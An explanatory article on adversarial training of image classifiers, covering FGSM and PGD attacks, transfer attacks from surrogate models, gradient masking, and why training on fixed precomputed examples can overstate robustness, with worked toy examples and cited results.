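# Why adversarial training on examples made with another model can give a misleading picture of robustness to gradient attacks

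## Adversarial training and where its examples come from

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models, especially image classifiers, harder to fool. The model is trained on inputs altered to make it fail, paired with their correct labels, and its weights are adjusted so that it gets more of them right. Producing these inputs usually takes several times as much computation as the rest of training, so practitioners often compute them once, or on another model, and reuse them.

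### Adversarial examples and the budget ε

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a nearly identical image that the network misclassified. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked GoogLeNet, a classifier for the ImageNet photograph collection. The network labels the original photograph "panda" and the altered copy "gibbon". The attack changed each pixel value by 0.007 on the network's internal scale, which equals one step between the 256 levels of an ordinary 8-bit image. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, reprints the pair to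 illustrate an unnoticeable change.

The perturbation budget, ε, limits how far an attacker can move each pixel value up or down, but the attacker can change every pixel at once. Researchers often use an ε of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. This allows a change of up to eight steps on the scale from 0 to 255. For MNIST, which contains handwritten digits that are almost pure black and white, they use values up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 76/255. A test with a budget above 0.5 would be meaningless, because an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey.

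Goodfellow and colleagues explain why very small changes to an input are enough to fool a model. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. An attacker who shifts every value by ε, in the direction of its weight's sign, raises that sum by ε·m·n, where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, so shifts too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Neural networks are not linear, but their designers favour components that behave almost linearly because those are easier to train.

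### Two ways to compute one

The same reasoning gives a recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the original input, y its correct label and θ the model's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL contains one slope for each pixel, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in that pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. The attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

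A single step works well only if the loss stays close to a straight line over the whole distance ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead, and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

In this formula, xᵗ is the altered input after t steps, α is the step size, and S is the set of permitted changes, which keep every pixel within ε of its original value. The projection Π moves any pixel outside this range to the nearest permitted value. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained on CIFAR-10 using seven steps with α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, starting each attack from a random point within the permitted range.

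The extra steps make the attack much stronger. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, attacked an ordinary ImageNet classifier with a clean accuracy (its accuracy on unaltered images) of about 78%. At ε = 8/255, a one-step attack reduced its accuracy to 27.2%, and the repeated version of the same attack reduced it to 1.8%. It is harder to say whether an even better gradient attack exists. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were nearly equal. They therefore conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better, which is reasonable given the evidence but unproven.

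### What the attacker can see

Both formulas contain θ, so an attacker needs the model's weights to apply them directly. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the weights and the training data. Defenders study this case because it is the worst one. An adaptive attack goes further because it is designed around the particular defence.

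Other attackers can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. If the outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores respond to small changes in the input. An attacker who sees only labels can still search along the boundary where the label changes. According to NIST, recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

In a transfer attack, an attacker with no useful access to the target model trains their own model, called a surrogate, runs FGSM or PGD on it, and submits the resulting examples to the target. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, remarks that an attacker who trains on their own data "relies somewhat on luck", because not every example that fools the surrogate also fools the target.

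One of the models that Mądry and colleagues trained shows how much measured robustness depends on which model is used to compute the attack. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.3%. Seven-step PGD at 8/255, computed on the model's own gradients, reduced this to 50.0%, and twenty steps reduced it to 45.8%. The same seven-step attack left accuracy at 64.2% when computed on a separately trained copy, and at 86.0%, barely below clean accuracy, when computed on a copy trained only on clean images. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs a model still gets right under attack, therefore means little unless one knows which attack was used, at what budget, and on which model's weights it was computed.

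### Why examples transfer at all

Szegedy and colleagues had already found that adversarial examples transfer between models, but unevenly. They altered MNIST images just enough to bring one model's accuracy to 0%, then tested other models on the same images. A linear classifier scored 12.9% on examples made with a similar linear classifier. A network with two hidden layers scored 79.7% on examples made with a wider network of the same design, which had needed smaller changes (both figures are converted from error rates). Some examples even fooled networks trained on a separate half of the data.

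The usual explanation for transfer is that models trained on similar data end up alike. Goodfellow's overview shows two simple classifiers, trained on different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s, whose weights look much the same, so the same changes fool both. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found that the adversarial directions around an input spanned a space of roughly 25 dimensions, and that two models shared a significant fraction of it. The models' decision boundaries also lay close together, even in directions chosen without any attack in mind. But they also constructed cases in which transfer fails, and concluded that a defence might stop transfer attacks while leaving the model open to direct ones.

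Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that some adversarial examples exploit faint patterns that do predict the label, which other models trained on the same data also pick up. Others exploit a quirk in one set of weights and so don't transfer. To tell them apart, the researchers retrained the attacked model four times from different random starts and measured how far each successful adversarial example moved the average output of the four new models. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 model at 8/255, only 0.2% of successful examples moved that average by less than a tenth of the typical distance between two classes. For an adversarially trained model, the share was 36.6%. A surrogate is therefore a worse guide to the remaining weaknesses of a robust model than to those of an ordinary one.

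Transfer also depends on the surrogate and the attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarially trained surrogates consistently produce more transferable examples than standard ones, which fits the gap between 64.2% and 86.0% above. Kurakin and colleagues found that many-step examples transfer somewhat less well than one-step examples, although they are more effective against the model used to make them.

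### The training objective

Mądry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard mathematical form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted change δ can cause for an input x with label y. Finding that δ is the same problem an attacker faces. The expectation 𝔼 averages this worst loss over the data distribution D. Training chooses the weights θ that make this average as small as possible, which is the outer minimum. If the worst loss is small for an input, no permitted change can fool the model on that input.

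The inner maximum depends on θ, so the worst change to an image may become harmless after the weights are updated. Fresh adversarial training therefore recomputes the examples at every step. For each batch of 32 images, Kurakin and colleagues attack 16 using the current network, then take one training step on the mixed batch. Danskin's theorem gives this procedure some theoretical support, because it shows that for smooth functions the gradient at the true inner maximum gives a direction that lowers the outer objective. Real networks are not perfectly smooth and PGD finds the maximum only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily.

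In experiments by Crawford and colleagues, switching from ordinary to adversarial training raised robust accuracy under 100-step PGD at 8/255 from 0.7% to 61.6%, but lowered clean accuracy from 94.1% to 87.8%.

### What the examples cost

A k-step attack needs k forward and backward passes through the network before the pass that updates the weights, so with ten-step PGD each batch takes about eleven times as much computation. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that adversarial training takes close to 100 times as long as ordinary training in the worst case, with most of that time spent generating examples. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) calls the standard method impractical at the scale of ImageNet for this reason.

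| Source of the training examples | Tied to the current weights? | Cost on top of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Current model, many steps (PGD) | Yes | k extra passes per batch for k steps |
| Current model, one step (FGSM) | Yes | One extra pass per batch |
| Surrogates, during training | No, unless the surrogate is a cut-down copy of the model | Passes through the surrogate, which may be smaller |
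| Stored before training | No | One attack per stored example, paid once, plus storage |
| Mixture of current model and stored examples | Partly | Extra passes only for the batches that attack the current model |

Adversarial training used mixtures from the start. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples and continually replaced a random part of it. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues renewed their supply throughout training so that the examples would "resist the current version of the model". In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), the best-known later use of a mixture, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues drew each batch's examples either from the model in training or from one of several finished models whose weights never changed. With n−1 finished models, and their gradients computed in advance, only every nth batch needs an attack on the current model.

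Much of the other work on reducing computation has tried to make the attack faster while still running it on the model's current weights. Shafahi and colleagues reuse the gradients already computed for the weight update, and report training 7 to 30 times faster than other strong methods. *Fast is better than free* (2020) returns to one-step FGSM with a random starting point. This reached 45% robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 in six minutes, while the method of Shafahi and colleagues had needed ten hours. The *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) lists a one-step method that trains in about half an hour and keeps 48.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (2020) skips the attack early in training, on the grounds that the finished model responds to adversarial examples from that period much as it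 does to unaltered images.

However, *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how, during one-step training, accuracy under PGD can collapse to nearly 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while accuracy under FGSM climbs, sometimes above clean accuracy. This is a second reason, besides saving computation, to take examples from another model. A model in training influences the examples computed from its own weights and can end up making them weak. As Tramèr and colleagues argue, it does not influence examples from a finished model.

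Surrogates remain attractive for large models because they save computation. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) train classifiers built on language models and perturb the internal activations instead of the text. An eight-step attack takes about two-thirds of their computation. They run the attack on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward (MLP) layers removed, which saves about 20% of the computation per training step. Adding a more efficient way of updating the weights brings the average saving to 29.6%, with what they call a moderate loss of robustness.

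An early result from Goodfellow and colleagues hints that testing a finished model on its own gradients may not be enough, whichever of these methods was used to train it. Their adversarially trained MNIST network kept 82.1% accuracy against FGSM examples computed on its own weights, and 80.4% against examples transferred from an undefended network (ε = 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, figures converted from error rates). The transferred examples lowered accuracy slightly more, although an attacker who holds the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, since they can use transferred examples too.

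A model can score well on transferred examples and still have a coverage gap, a weakness that its training examples do not expose but that an attack using its own gradients finds. It can also score well against a gradient attack because of gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but the model's gradients no longer lead to them.

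## Theory: why a fixed set is an easier problem than an attacker who sees the model

### A bound in the wrong direction

Take any rule that assigns a permitted change δ₀(x, y) to each input without using the weights θ of the model in training. A fixed example set is the output of such a rule. The worst permitted change is at least as bad as this one, so for every θ

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta_0(x,y), y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

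The left side is the loss on the fixed set, and the right side is the worst-case loss. If training drives the left side to zero, the inequality implies only that the worst-case loss is at least zero, which was already true.

A fixed set of examples can reveal a real weakness in a model, but it can't rule out others, because a model that passes every stored example may still fail on some other permitted change. Accuracy on the fixed set is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) warns that such a bound "may give a false sense of security".

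*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue et al., 2018) compares measuring robustness with ordinary testing. The average loss on a random sample of clean inputs is an unbiased estimate of the true average, but the loss under any particular attack tends to underestimate the worst-case loss. Even PGD on the model's own weights can miss the worst permitted change, though a white-box attacker can add steps and restarts to search more thoroughly. More effort on a surrogate may not help, because even its strongest examples need not transfer to the model being tested.

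A model's accuracy on a fixed set of adversarial examples can disappear entirely when the attacker can see the model. Uesato and colleagues tested a defence that puts an image-cleaning network in front of an ImageNet classifier. The defended model kept 75% accuracy on examples computed on the classifier alone at ε = 2/255, but accuracy fell to 0% when they ran PGD through the cleaning network and the classifier together. PGD found these adversarial examples using the full model's gradients, so gradient masking does not explain the 75%.

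Adding surrogates tightens the lower bound, but it remains a lower bound. One version of *PubDef* (2023) trains on whichever transfer attack from a list currently gives the highest loss. That loss is the maximum over a few stored changes per image, so it cannot exceed the maximum over all permitted changes.

A defender needs an upper bound on classification error. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) point out that cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is such a bound, so making it small at an input rules out an error there. Training on a fixed set gives this assurance only at the stored points.

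Robey and colleagues also show that the change that maximises the loss may not cause an error, even when another permitted change would. Suppose one change leaves a ten-class model almost undecided, with the correct class barely ahead at about 10%. The model still answers correctly, although the cross-entropy is about 2.3. Another change causes an error by putting the correct class just below 50% and a wrong one just above, with a loss of only about 0.7. An attack that maximises cross-entropy picks the first change and misses the adversarial example. They instead maximise each wrong class's lead over the correct class separately and keep the best result. If every maximisation succeeds, this method finds an adversarial example whenever one exists.

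### Who moves first

The same inequality applies to a game between an attacker and a defender, where the order of moves matters. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, compare an attacker who sees the classifier with one who must commit to altered inputs before the defender chooses it. The attacker who commits first can never do better than the one who sees the classifier. A fixed set puts the attacker in this weaker position, and its changes are usually poor choices even for an attacker who moves first, because whoever built the set chose them to fool a surrogate.

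Their example uses three points on a line. The two labels are equally common. Inputs with label −1 are at 0, and inputs with label +1 are at −1 or +1 with equal probability. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers. One predicts +1 only for inputs below −0.5, and the other predicts +1 only for inputs above 0.5.

Suppose the defender uses the first classifier. An attacker who knows this moves the negative inputs to −1 and the positive inputs to 0, and accuracy falls to 0%. If the attacker had committed in advance to moving every negative input to +1, the same classifier would classify all of those correctly, and its accuracy would be 50%.

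Meunier and colleagues prove that the attacker gains nothing by moving second if both sides can randomise. The defender then picks a classifier at random, and the attacker sees the probabilities but not which classifier is drawn. Some fixed mixture of attacks is then as hard to defend against as an attacker who sees the defender's strategy. In the example, that mixture sends half of the negative inputs to each side.

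However, a defender would have to find this mixture, and even though it is the hardest fixed set in this game, scores on it cannot separate a robust strategy from a fragile one. Either classifier alone gets 25% on the mixture, and so does choosing between them by coin toss. Against an attacker who sees the strategy, the coin toss still gets 25%, but either classifier alone gets 0%.

Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, repeatedly attacked and retrained a network on MNIST. FGSM with ε = 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced the original network's accuracy to 6.7%. After they retrained it on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, its accuracy against that attack was 98.9% (both figures converted from error rates). A new FGSM attack, computed on the retrained network, succeeded again. Each retrained network resisted the attack just before it, but not necessarily earlier or later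 ones. It took 80 rounds to reach moderate robustness.

### What Danskin's theorem requires

Danskin's theorem, the usual justification for adversarial training, gives the slope of the worst-case loss. Write φ(θ) for that loss on a single input:

$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y), \qquad \nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L\big(\theta, x+\delta^*(\theta), y\big)$$

The second equation is the theorem for the case in which a single change δ*(θ) gives the highest loss. In that case, one can compute the gradient by finding δ*(θ), holding it fixed and differentiating the ordinary loss there.

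This works only at the current weights, where the loss at δ*(θ) equals the worst-case loss and has the same gradient. The loss at any other change to the input is lower, and its gradient may point in any direction.

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) illustrates the requirement using a network with a single weight θ. For an input x′, the network outputs max(θx′, 0). The correct output is 0, and the loss is the output squared. The attacker chooses x′ between −1 and 1. At θ = 1 the worst input is x′ = 1, where the loss is 1 and its slope with respect to θ is 2, so training correctly moves θ towards 0. If the attack stops at x′ = 0 instead, the slope is 0 and training cannot move θ.

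A surrogate can cause the same failure even if the attack on it is perfect. Suppose the surrogate has weight −1, so its worst input is x′ = −1. On that input, the model with θ = 1 has an output, loss and slope of 0. Training on it therefore leaves θ at 1, and the model gets a perfect score on the fixed set while its worst-case loss is 1.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that, because adversarial examples transfer between models, examples made with another model should come close to solving the inner maximisation in practice. This is plausible for a model that has not yet trained on them. But training lowers the loss on these examples, so the approximation gets worse as training succeeds if other examples with a higher loss still exist.

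The theorem also supports fresh adversarial training less strongly than it first seemed. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the corollary that Mądry and colleagues drew from the theorem. If several changes to an input tie for the highest loss, an update that lowers the loss at one of them can raise it at another, which raises the worst-case loss. An update direction that reliably lowers the worst-case loss has to take all the tied changes into account. Latorre and colleagues built a method that approximates such a direction, and with it robustness on CIFAR-10 rose faster early in training. But ordinary PGD training still worked better for networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, which are both standard components, and they say that current theory cannot explain why.

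PGD may also find only a local maximum of the loss. Mądry and colleagues answer that the theorem still holds for a weaker attacker, confined to the part of the permitted range where that local maximum is the highest point. For a fixed set, the same argument confines the attacker to a single point. Each update then makes progress against an attacker who can make only one change to each image, already known to the defender.

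### A worked example with three features

Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let each input have three features:

- x₁ = 0.5y
- x₂ = 0.5y
- x₃ = y with probability 0.9, and −y otherwise

The attacker can shift every feature by up to ε = 0.6. This is enough to reverse the sign of x₁ or x₂, since 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, but it can only shrink x₃ from 1 to 0.4.

The surrogate's prediction is the sign of x₁. Its gradient with respect to x₂ and x₃ is zero, so FGSM shifts only x₁, by −0.6y. Every example in the fixed set therefore has x₁ = −0.1y, x₂ = 0.5y and an unchanged x₃, and the surrogate's accuracy on the set is 0%.

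Another model predicts the label from the sign of x₂ and gets every example in the fixed set right, because the set leaves x₂ intact. A model that uses the sign of x₃ instead is wrong on the 10% of inputs where x₃ disagrees with the label. A white-box attacker shifts whichever feature the model uses.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on the fixed set | Accuracy under white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
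| Sign of x₂ | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Sign of x₃ | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The transfer test ranks the first model above the second, although the first has no robustness. No model can beat the second under white-box attack, because an attacker can always set x₁ and x₂ to 0, leaving only x₃ to classify by. The transfer test misses the first model's failure only because its fixed set doesn't include the inputs that cause it. A single FGSM step on the model's own score finds such an input.

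Training on the fixed set increases the loss under white-box attack. Give x₂ a weight w and use the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score in favour of the correct label. Here m is 0.5w on the fixed set and −0.1w under white-box attack. As w grows from 10 to 100, the loss on the fixed set drops from 0.007 to almost zero, while the loss under white-box attack rises from 1.3 to 10.

Adding a second surrogate that uses x₂ does not solve the problem. The fixed set then contains some examples with x₁ shifted and others with x₂ shifted. A model that predicts the sign of x₁ + x₂ gets all of them right, because the intact feature outweighs the shifted one (0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4). A white-box attacker shifts both features at once, and accuracy falls to 0%.

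A third surrogate that uses the sum would close this gap for linear models that also train on clean data. More flexible models can still fit the stored examples without being robust. For example, a rule could predict the sign of x₁ when |x₁| is above 0.3 and the opposite sign when |x₁| is below 0.3. This rule gets 100% on clean inputs, where x₁ = 0.5y, and 100% on all three sets of stored examples, where x₁ is either 0.5y or −0.1y. An attacker who sees the rule can reduce accuracy to 0% by moving x₁ to 0.1y, which lies between the two values in the training data.

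In this example, minimising the true worst-case loss gives a linear model the right weights. A positive weight on x₁ or x₂ lowers the worst-case score by 0.1 per unit of weight, and a negative weight lowers it by 1.1, so the best weight on each is zero. A positive weight on x₃ helps on nine inputs out of ten.

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, analyse a general version of this setting, with one strong feature like x₃ and many weak ones. They call a feature non-robust if its average size is at most ε, so an attacker can push its average to zero or beyond. Their first theorem shows that when a linear model is refitted completely to adversarial examples made against its predecessor, its weight on each non-robust feature either changes sign or becomes zero.

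In the three-feature example, an attack on a model with a positive weight on x₂ moves that feature to −0.1y. Refitting the model then makes the weight negative. The next attack moves the feature to 1.1y, and refitting makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that this process never converges if there are enough non-robust features and the regularisation (a penalty on large weights) is strong enough.

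They present this as a problem with adversarial training in general. In practice, though, training takes only a small step between attacks, so the theorem only loosely describes adversarial training with fresh examples. It more closely matches training to completion on a fixed set of examples made with an earlier checkpoint.

Results in learning theory also suggest that a learner needs answers about its current model. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) studies models whose inputs are strings of bits, where the attacker can flip a limited number of them. The paper first lets the learner query the correct label of any point near a training input. For simple rules such as "all of these bits are 1", with uniformly random inputs, the number of examples and queries needed still grows exponentially with the number of bits the attacker can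 flip. The paper then lets the learner submit its current model and receive a nearby point where that model is wrong, if one exists. This makes robust learning possible without assumptions about the input distribution, provided that the search covers every change the attacker can make. If the search radius is any smaller, robust learning is impossible for many kinds of rules.

A fixed set resembles the first kind of help because it supplies correctly labelled points near the training data, chosen without regard to the current model. The match is imperfect because Gourdeau and colleagues require the model to agree with the true rule at every nearby point, even where the true label changes. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) uses the definition applied to images, in which the label stays the same throughout the permitted range, and also studies a learner that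 submits its current model to a perfect attack. In that setting, robust learning is possible exactly when the family of models can be learned online, from examples that arrive one at a time in an order an opponent may choose.

### What stored attacks can guarantee

Tramèr and colleagues support training on other models' examples with a theorem borrowed from domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one kind of data and tested on another. The training data come from k static attackers, A₁ to A_k, each of which alters inputs using its own already trained model. The test data come from a future attacker, A*. Informally, their Theorem 1 is that a model robust to the static attackers has bounded error against A* if A* is not "much stronger", on average, than the static attackers.

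Their Appendix B defines the difference between attackers through the behaviour of pairs of models:

$$\mathrm{disc}(A_{\text{train}}, A^*) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\;\sup_{h_1,h_2\in H}\Big|\Pr_{A_i}[h_1(x)=h_2(x)] - \Pr_{A^*}[h_1(x)=h_2(x)]\Big|$$

H is the family of models that training could produce. For each static attacker, the formula looks for the two models whose rate of agreement changes most when A* replaces that attacker. Tramèr and colleagues explain that the discrepancy is small if both sets of attacks rank models by robustness in a similar way. With probability at least 1 − p,

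$$\sup_{h\in H}\big|\hat R(h,A_{\text{train}}) - R(h,A^*)\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{disc}(A_{\text{train}},A^*) + 2R_N(H) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/p)}{N}}\right)$$

On the left, R̂ is the average loss on the N stored training examples, and R is the expected loss against the future attacker. R_N(H) measures how easily models in the family can fit random labels. Both R_N(H) and the last term shrink as N grows, but the discrepancy stays the same.

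In the three-feature example, let A* be the attack that shifts only x₂. The model that uses x₂ and the model that uses x₁ + x₂ agree on every example in the original fixed set but disagree on every example from A*, so the discrepancy is 1, its maximum. The guarantee therefore allows a model's error rates on the fixed set and on A* to differ by up to 100 percentage points, and for the model that uses x₂ they differ by that much.

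The theorem is most useful for transfer attackers who resemble the ones used in training. Even against those attackers, it may guarantee little for large neural networks, because a flexible enough family of models will contain some pair that agree on one set of examples and disagree on another. Tramèr and colleagues consider stronger guarantees out of reach for tasks the size of ImageNet, and turn to experiments.

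A white-box attacker violates the assumption in a more basic way. In the theorem, A* is the same distribution of altered inputs for every model in H. This holds for a transfer attacker who never sees the trained weights. But a white-box attacker computes a different distribution for each model after training, so the defender has no single A* to compare with the static attackers.

One could still apply the definition to the attack on the model that training produces. But training has selected that model for its low loss on the stored attacks, and the attacker then selects the permitted changes that give it the highest loss, so the new attack can be much stronger than the stored ones. Mądry and colleagues also conclude that training on examples from similar networks is not an effective white-box defence, because PGD can reliably find adversarial examples for the resulting models.

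## Theory and measurement: how training can hide a weakness from gradient attacks

Adversarial training can unintentionally cause gradient masking if the training examples are generated using the model's current weights. Testing the model with a white-box gradient attack then overstates its robustness.

### Where the term comes from

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) used the term "gradient masking" for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. One such model is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Its output is constant over regions of the input space, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and FGSM has no direction to follow. A small change to an input may still give it the wrong label.

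They tested the idea on defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's class probabilities instead of plain labels. FGSM failed on distilled MNIST networks when it used their own gradients. They then used each network to label synthetic images, trained a surrogate on those labels and ran FGSM on the surrogate. The resulting examples fooled the distilled networks at every setting tested. They hypothesize that distillation flattens a network's output around the training points, while the surrogate keeps the slopes that an attacker needs.

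*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes that a transfer attack can evade any defence that makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't correct the model's wrong predictions on them. This holds only to the extent that examples made on the surrogate also fool the defended model.

A nearest-neighbour classifier masks its gradients by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) distinguishes such cases from models whose gradients come to point the wrong way during training. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes networks that seem to have learned masking although no feature of their design explains it. The best-studied cause of learned masking is adversarial training with a one-step attack.

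### Two ways to lower the training loss

Training with FGSM replaces the inner maximum of the adversarial training objective with the result of a single step:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}(\theta), y\big)\Big]$$

The weights θ now affect the loss twice. They determine how the model classifies the altered image, and they also determine which altered image, x_FGSM(θ), the attack produces. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a flexible enough model can therefore minimise this objective in two very different ways. If the model is robust, then

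$$L\big(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}(\theta), y\big) \;\approx\; \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; 0$$

No permitted change causes a high loss, so the change that FGSM picks doesn't either. But there is also a degenerate minimum, where

$$L\big(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}(\theta), y\big) \;\ll\; \max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here FGSM produces a harmless change, although adversarial examples exist elsewhere in the permitted range. Training computes only the left-hand side, which is low in both cases. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designers did not intend.

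Each weight update lowers the loss on the image that FGSM has just returned. The sign function in FGSM is flat except where a slope passes through zero, so its derivative gives the update no information about how a change in θ would redirect the attack. Training therefore does not search for ways to weaken FGSM, but every update also alters the slopes at the original image as a side effect. If enough of them change sign, the next FGSM image is much easier to classify, the loss drops, and the objective does nothing to push the weights back.

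### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that the attacker can change a single number by δ, with ε = 0.6, and that the model is correct whenever its score for the true label is positive. The score is

$$s(\delta) = \begin{cases} 1+\delta & \text{if } \delta \le 0.1 \\ 1.1 - 4(\delta - 0.1) & \text{if } \delta > 0.1 \end{cases}$$

The score turns negative at δ = 0.375 and reaches −0.9 at δ = 0.6, so more than a third of the positive range of δ gives adversarial examples. But at δ = 0 the score rises as δ increases, so FGSM moves in the negative direction, to δ = −0.6, where the score is still 0.4.

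| Attack | Gradient measured at | Final δ | Score | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0 | −0.6 | 0.4 | Correct |
| Random step of −0.3, then a gradient step of 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.4 | Correct |
| Random step of +0.3, then a gradient step of 0.3 | +0.3 | +0.6 | −0.9 | Wrong |
| FGSM on a surrogate whose score falls steadily as δ grows | Surrogate, at 0 | +0.6 | −0.9 | Wrong |

If the attack starts with a random step of 0.3 in either direction, it succeeds half the time. The transfer attack always succeeds because the surrogate's slope at δ = 0 does not have the misleading sign.

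A model whose score falls in a straight line from 1 at δ = 0 to −0.9 at δ = 0.6 has the same original and worst-case scores as this bent model. With the logistic loss used earlier, log(1 + e^(−s)), the worst-case loss is 1.24 for both. FGSM reaches this loss on the straight model but only 0.51 on the bent one. FGSM training would therefore favor the bent model, although it is no more robust.

PGD with short steps from δ = 0 also fails, ending at −0.6 however many steps it takes. If PGD starts from a random point in the range, it succeeds whenever that point is above 0.1, which happens 5 times in 12. Ten random restarts find an adversarial example with a probability of 99.5%. An image can be changed in far more directions than this one-dimensional input, so an iterative attack can often succeed despite a misleading slope, even when it starts at the original image.

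### The same failure on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues adversarially trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet using a one-step variant of FGSM that pushes each image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Under this attack at ε = 16/255, the network's accuracy was 73.9%, close to its 77.6% on clean images, while an ordinary network's accuracy was 29.5%. When they repeated the attack in 20 steps of 1/255, accuracy fell to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network. Under another iterative attack, which raises the loss on the true label, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 23.2%, slightly below the ordinary network's 25.9%.

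These scores have two possible explanations. The network might have learned to resist one-step examples while remaining vulnerable to stronger ones, or it might have made the one-step attack itself weaker. Kurakin and colleagues treated the one-step robustness as real. They expected the network to be fairly safe from an attacker without access to its weights, because iterative examples transferred poorly between networks.

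Tramèr and colleagues tested this network and found strong evidence that training had weakened the one-step attack. On 1,000 test images, the attack reached an average of 19% of the highest loss an iterative attack could find for an ordinary Inception v3 network, but only 7% for the adversarially trained one. The true maximum loss could be higher, which would make both percentages smaller. They also compared the directions of the one-step and iterative changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It fell from 0.13 to 0.02 with adversarial training. The average length of the gradients rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so they had not vanished as they do in a flat region, but they were a poor guide to the loss further from the image.

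They then attacked both networks in several ways at ε = 16/256. The accuracies below are converted from error rates.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Network trained on one-step examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| One step, own gradients | 30.4% | 73.4% |
| One step, transferred from Inception v4 | 56.2% | 63.7% |
| Two steps, own gradients | 13.7% | 41.7% |
| Random first step, then one step on own gradients | 20.0% | 35.2% |

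A one-step attack on the ordinary network's own gradients did far more damage than a transferred one. For the adversarially trained network, the transferred attack did more damage. This was also true of the 2014 MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues, but by a much smaller margin.

The attack used half of its perturbation budget on a random first step and the rest on a single gradient step. On the adversarially trained network, this worked better than two gradient steps, so the gradient at the original image was less useful for the first step than a random direction. On the ordinary network, two gradient steps worked better.

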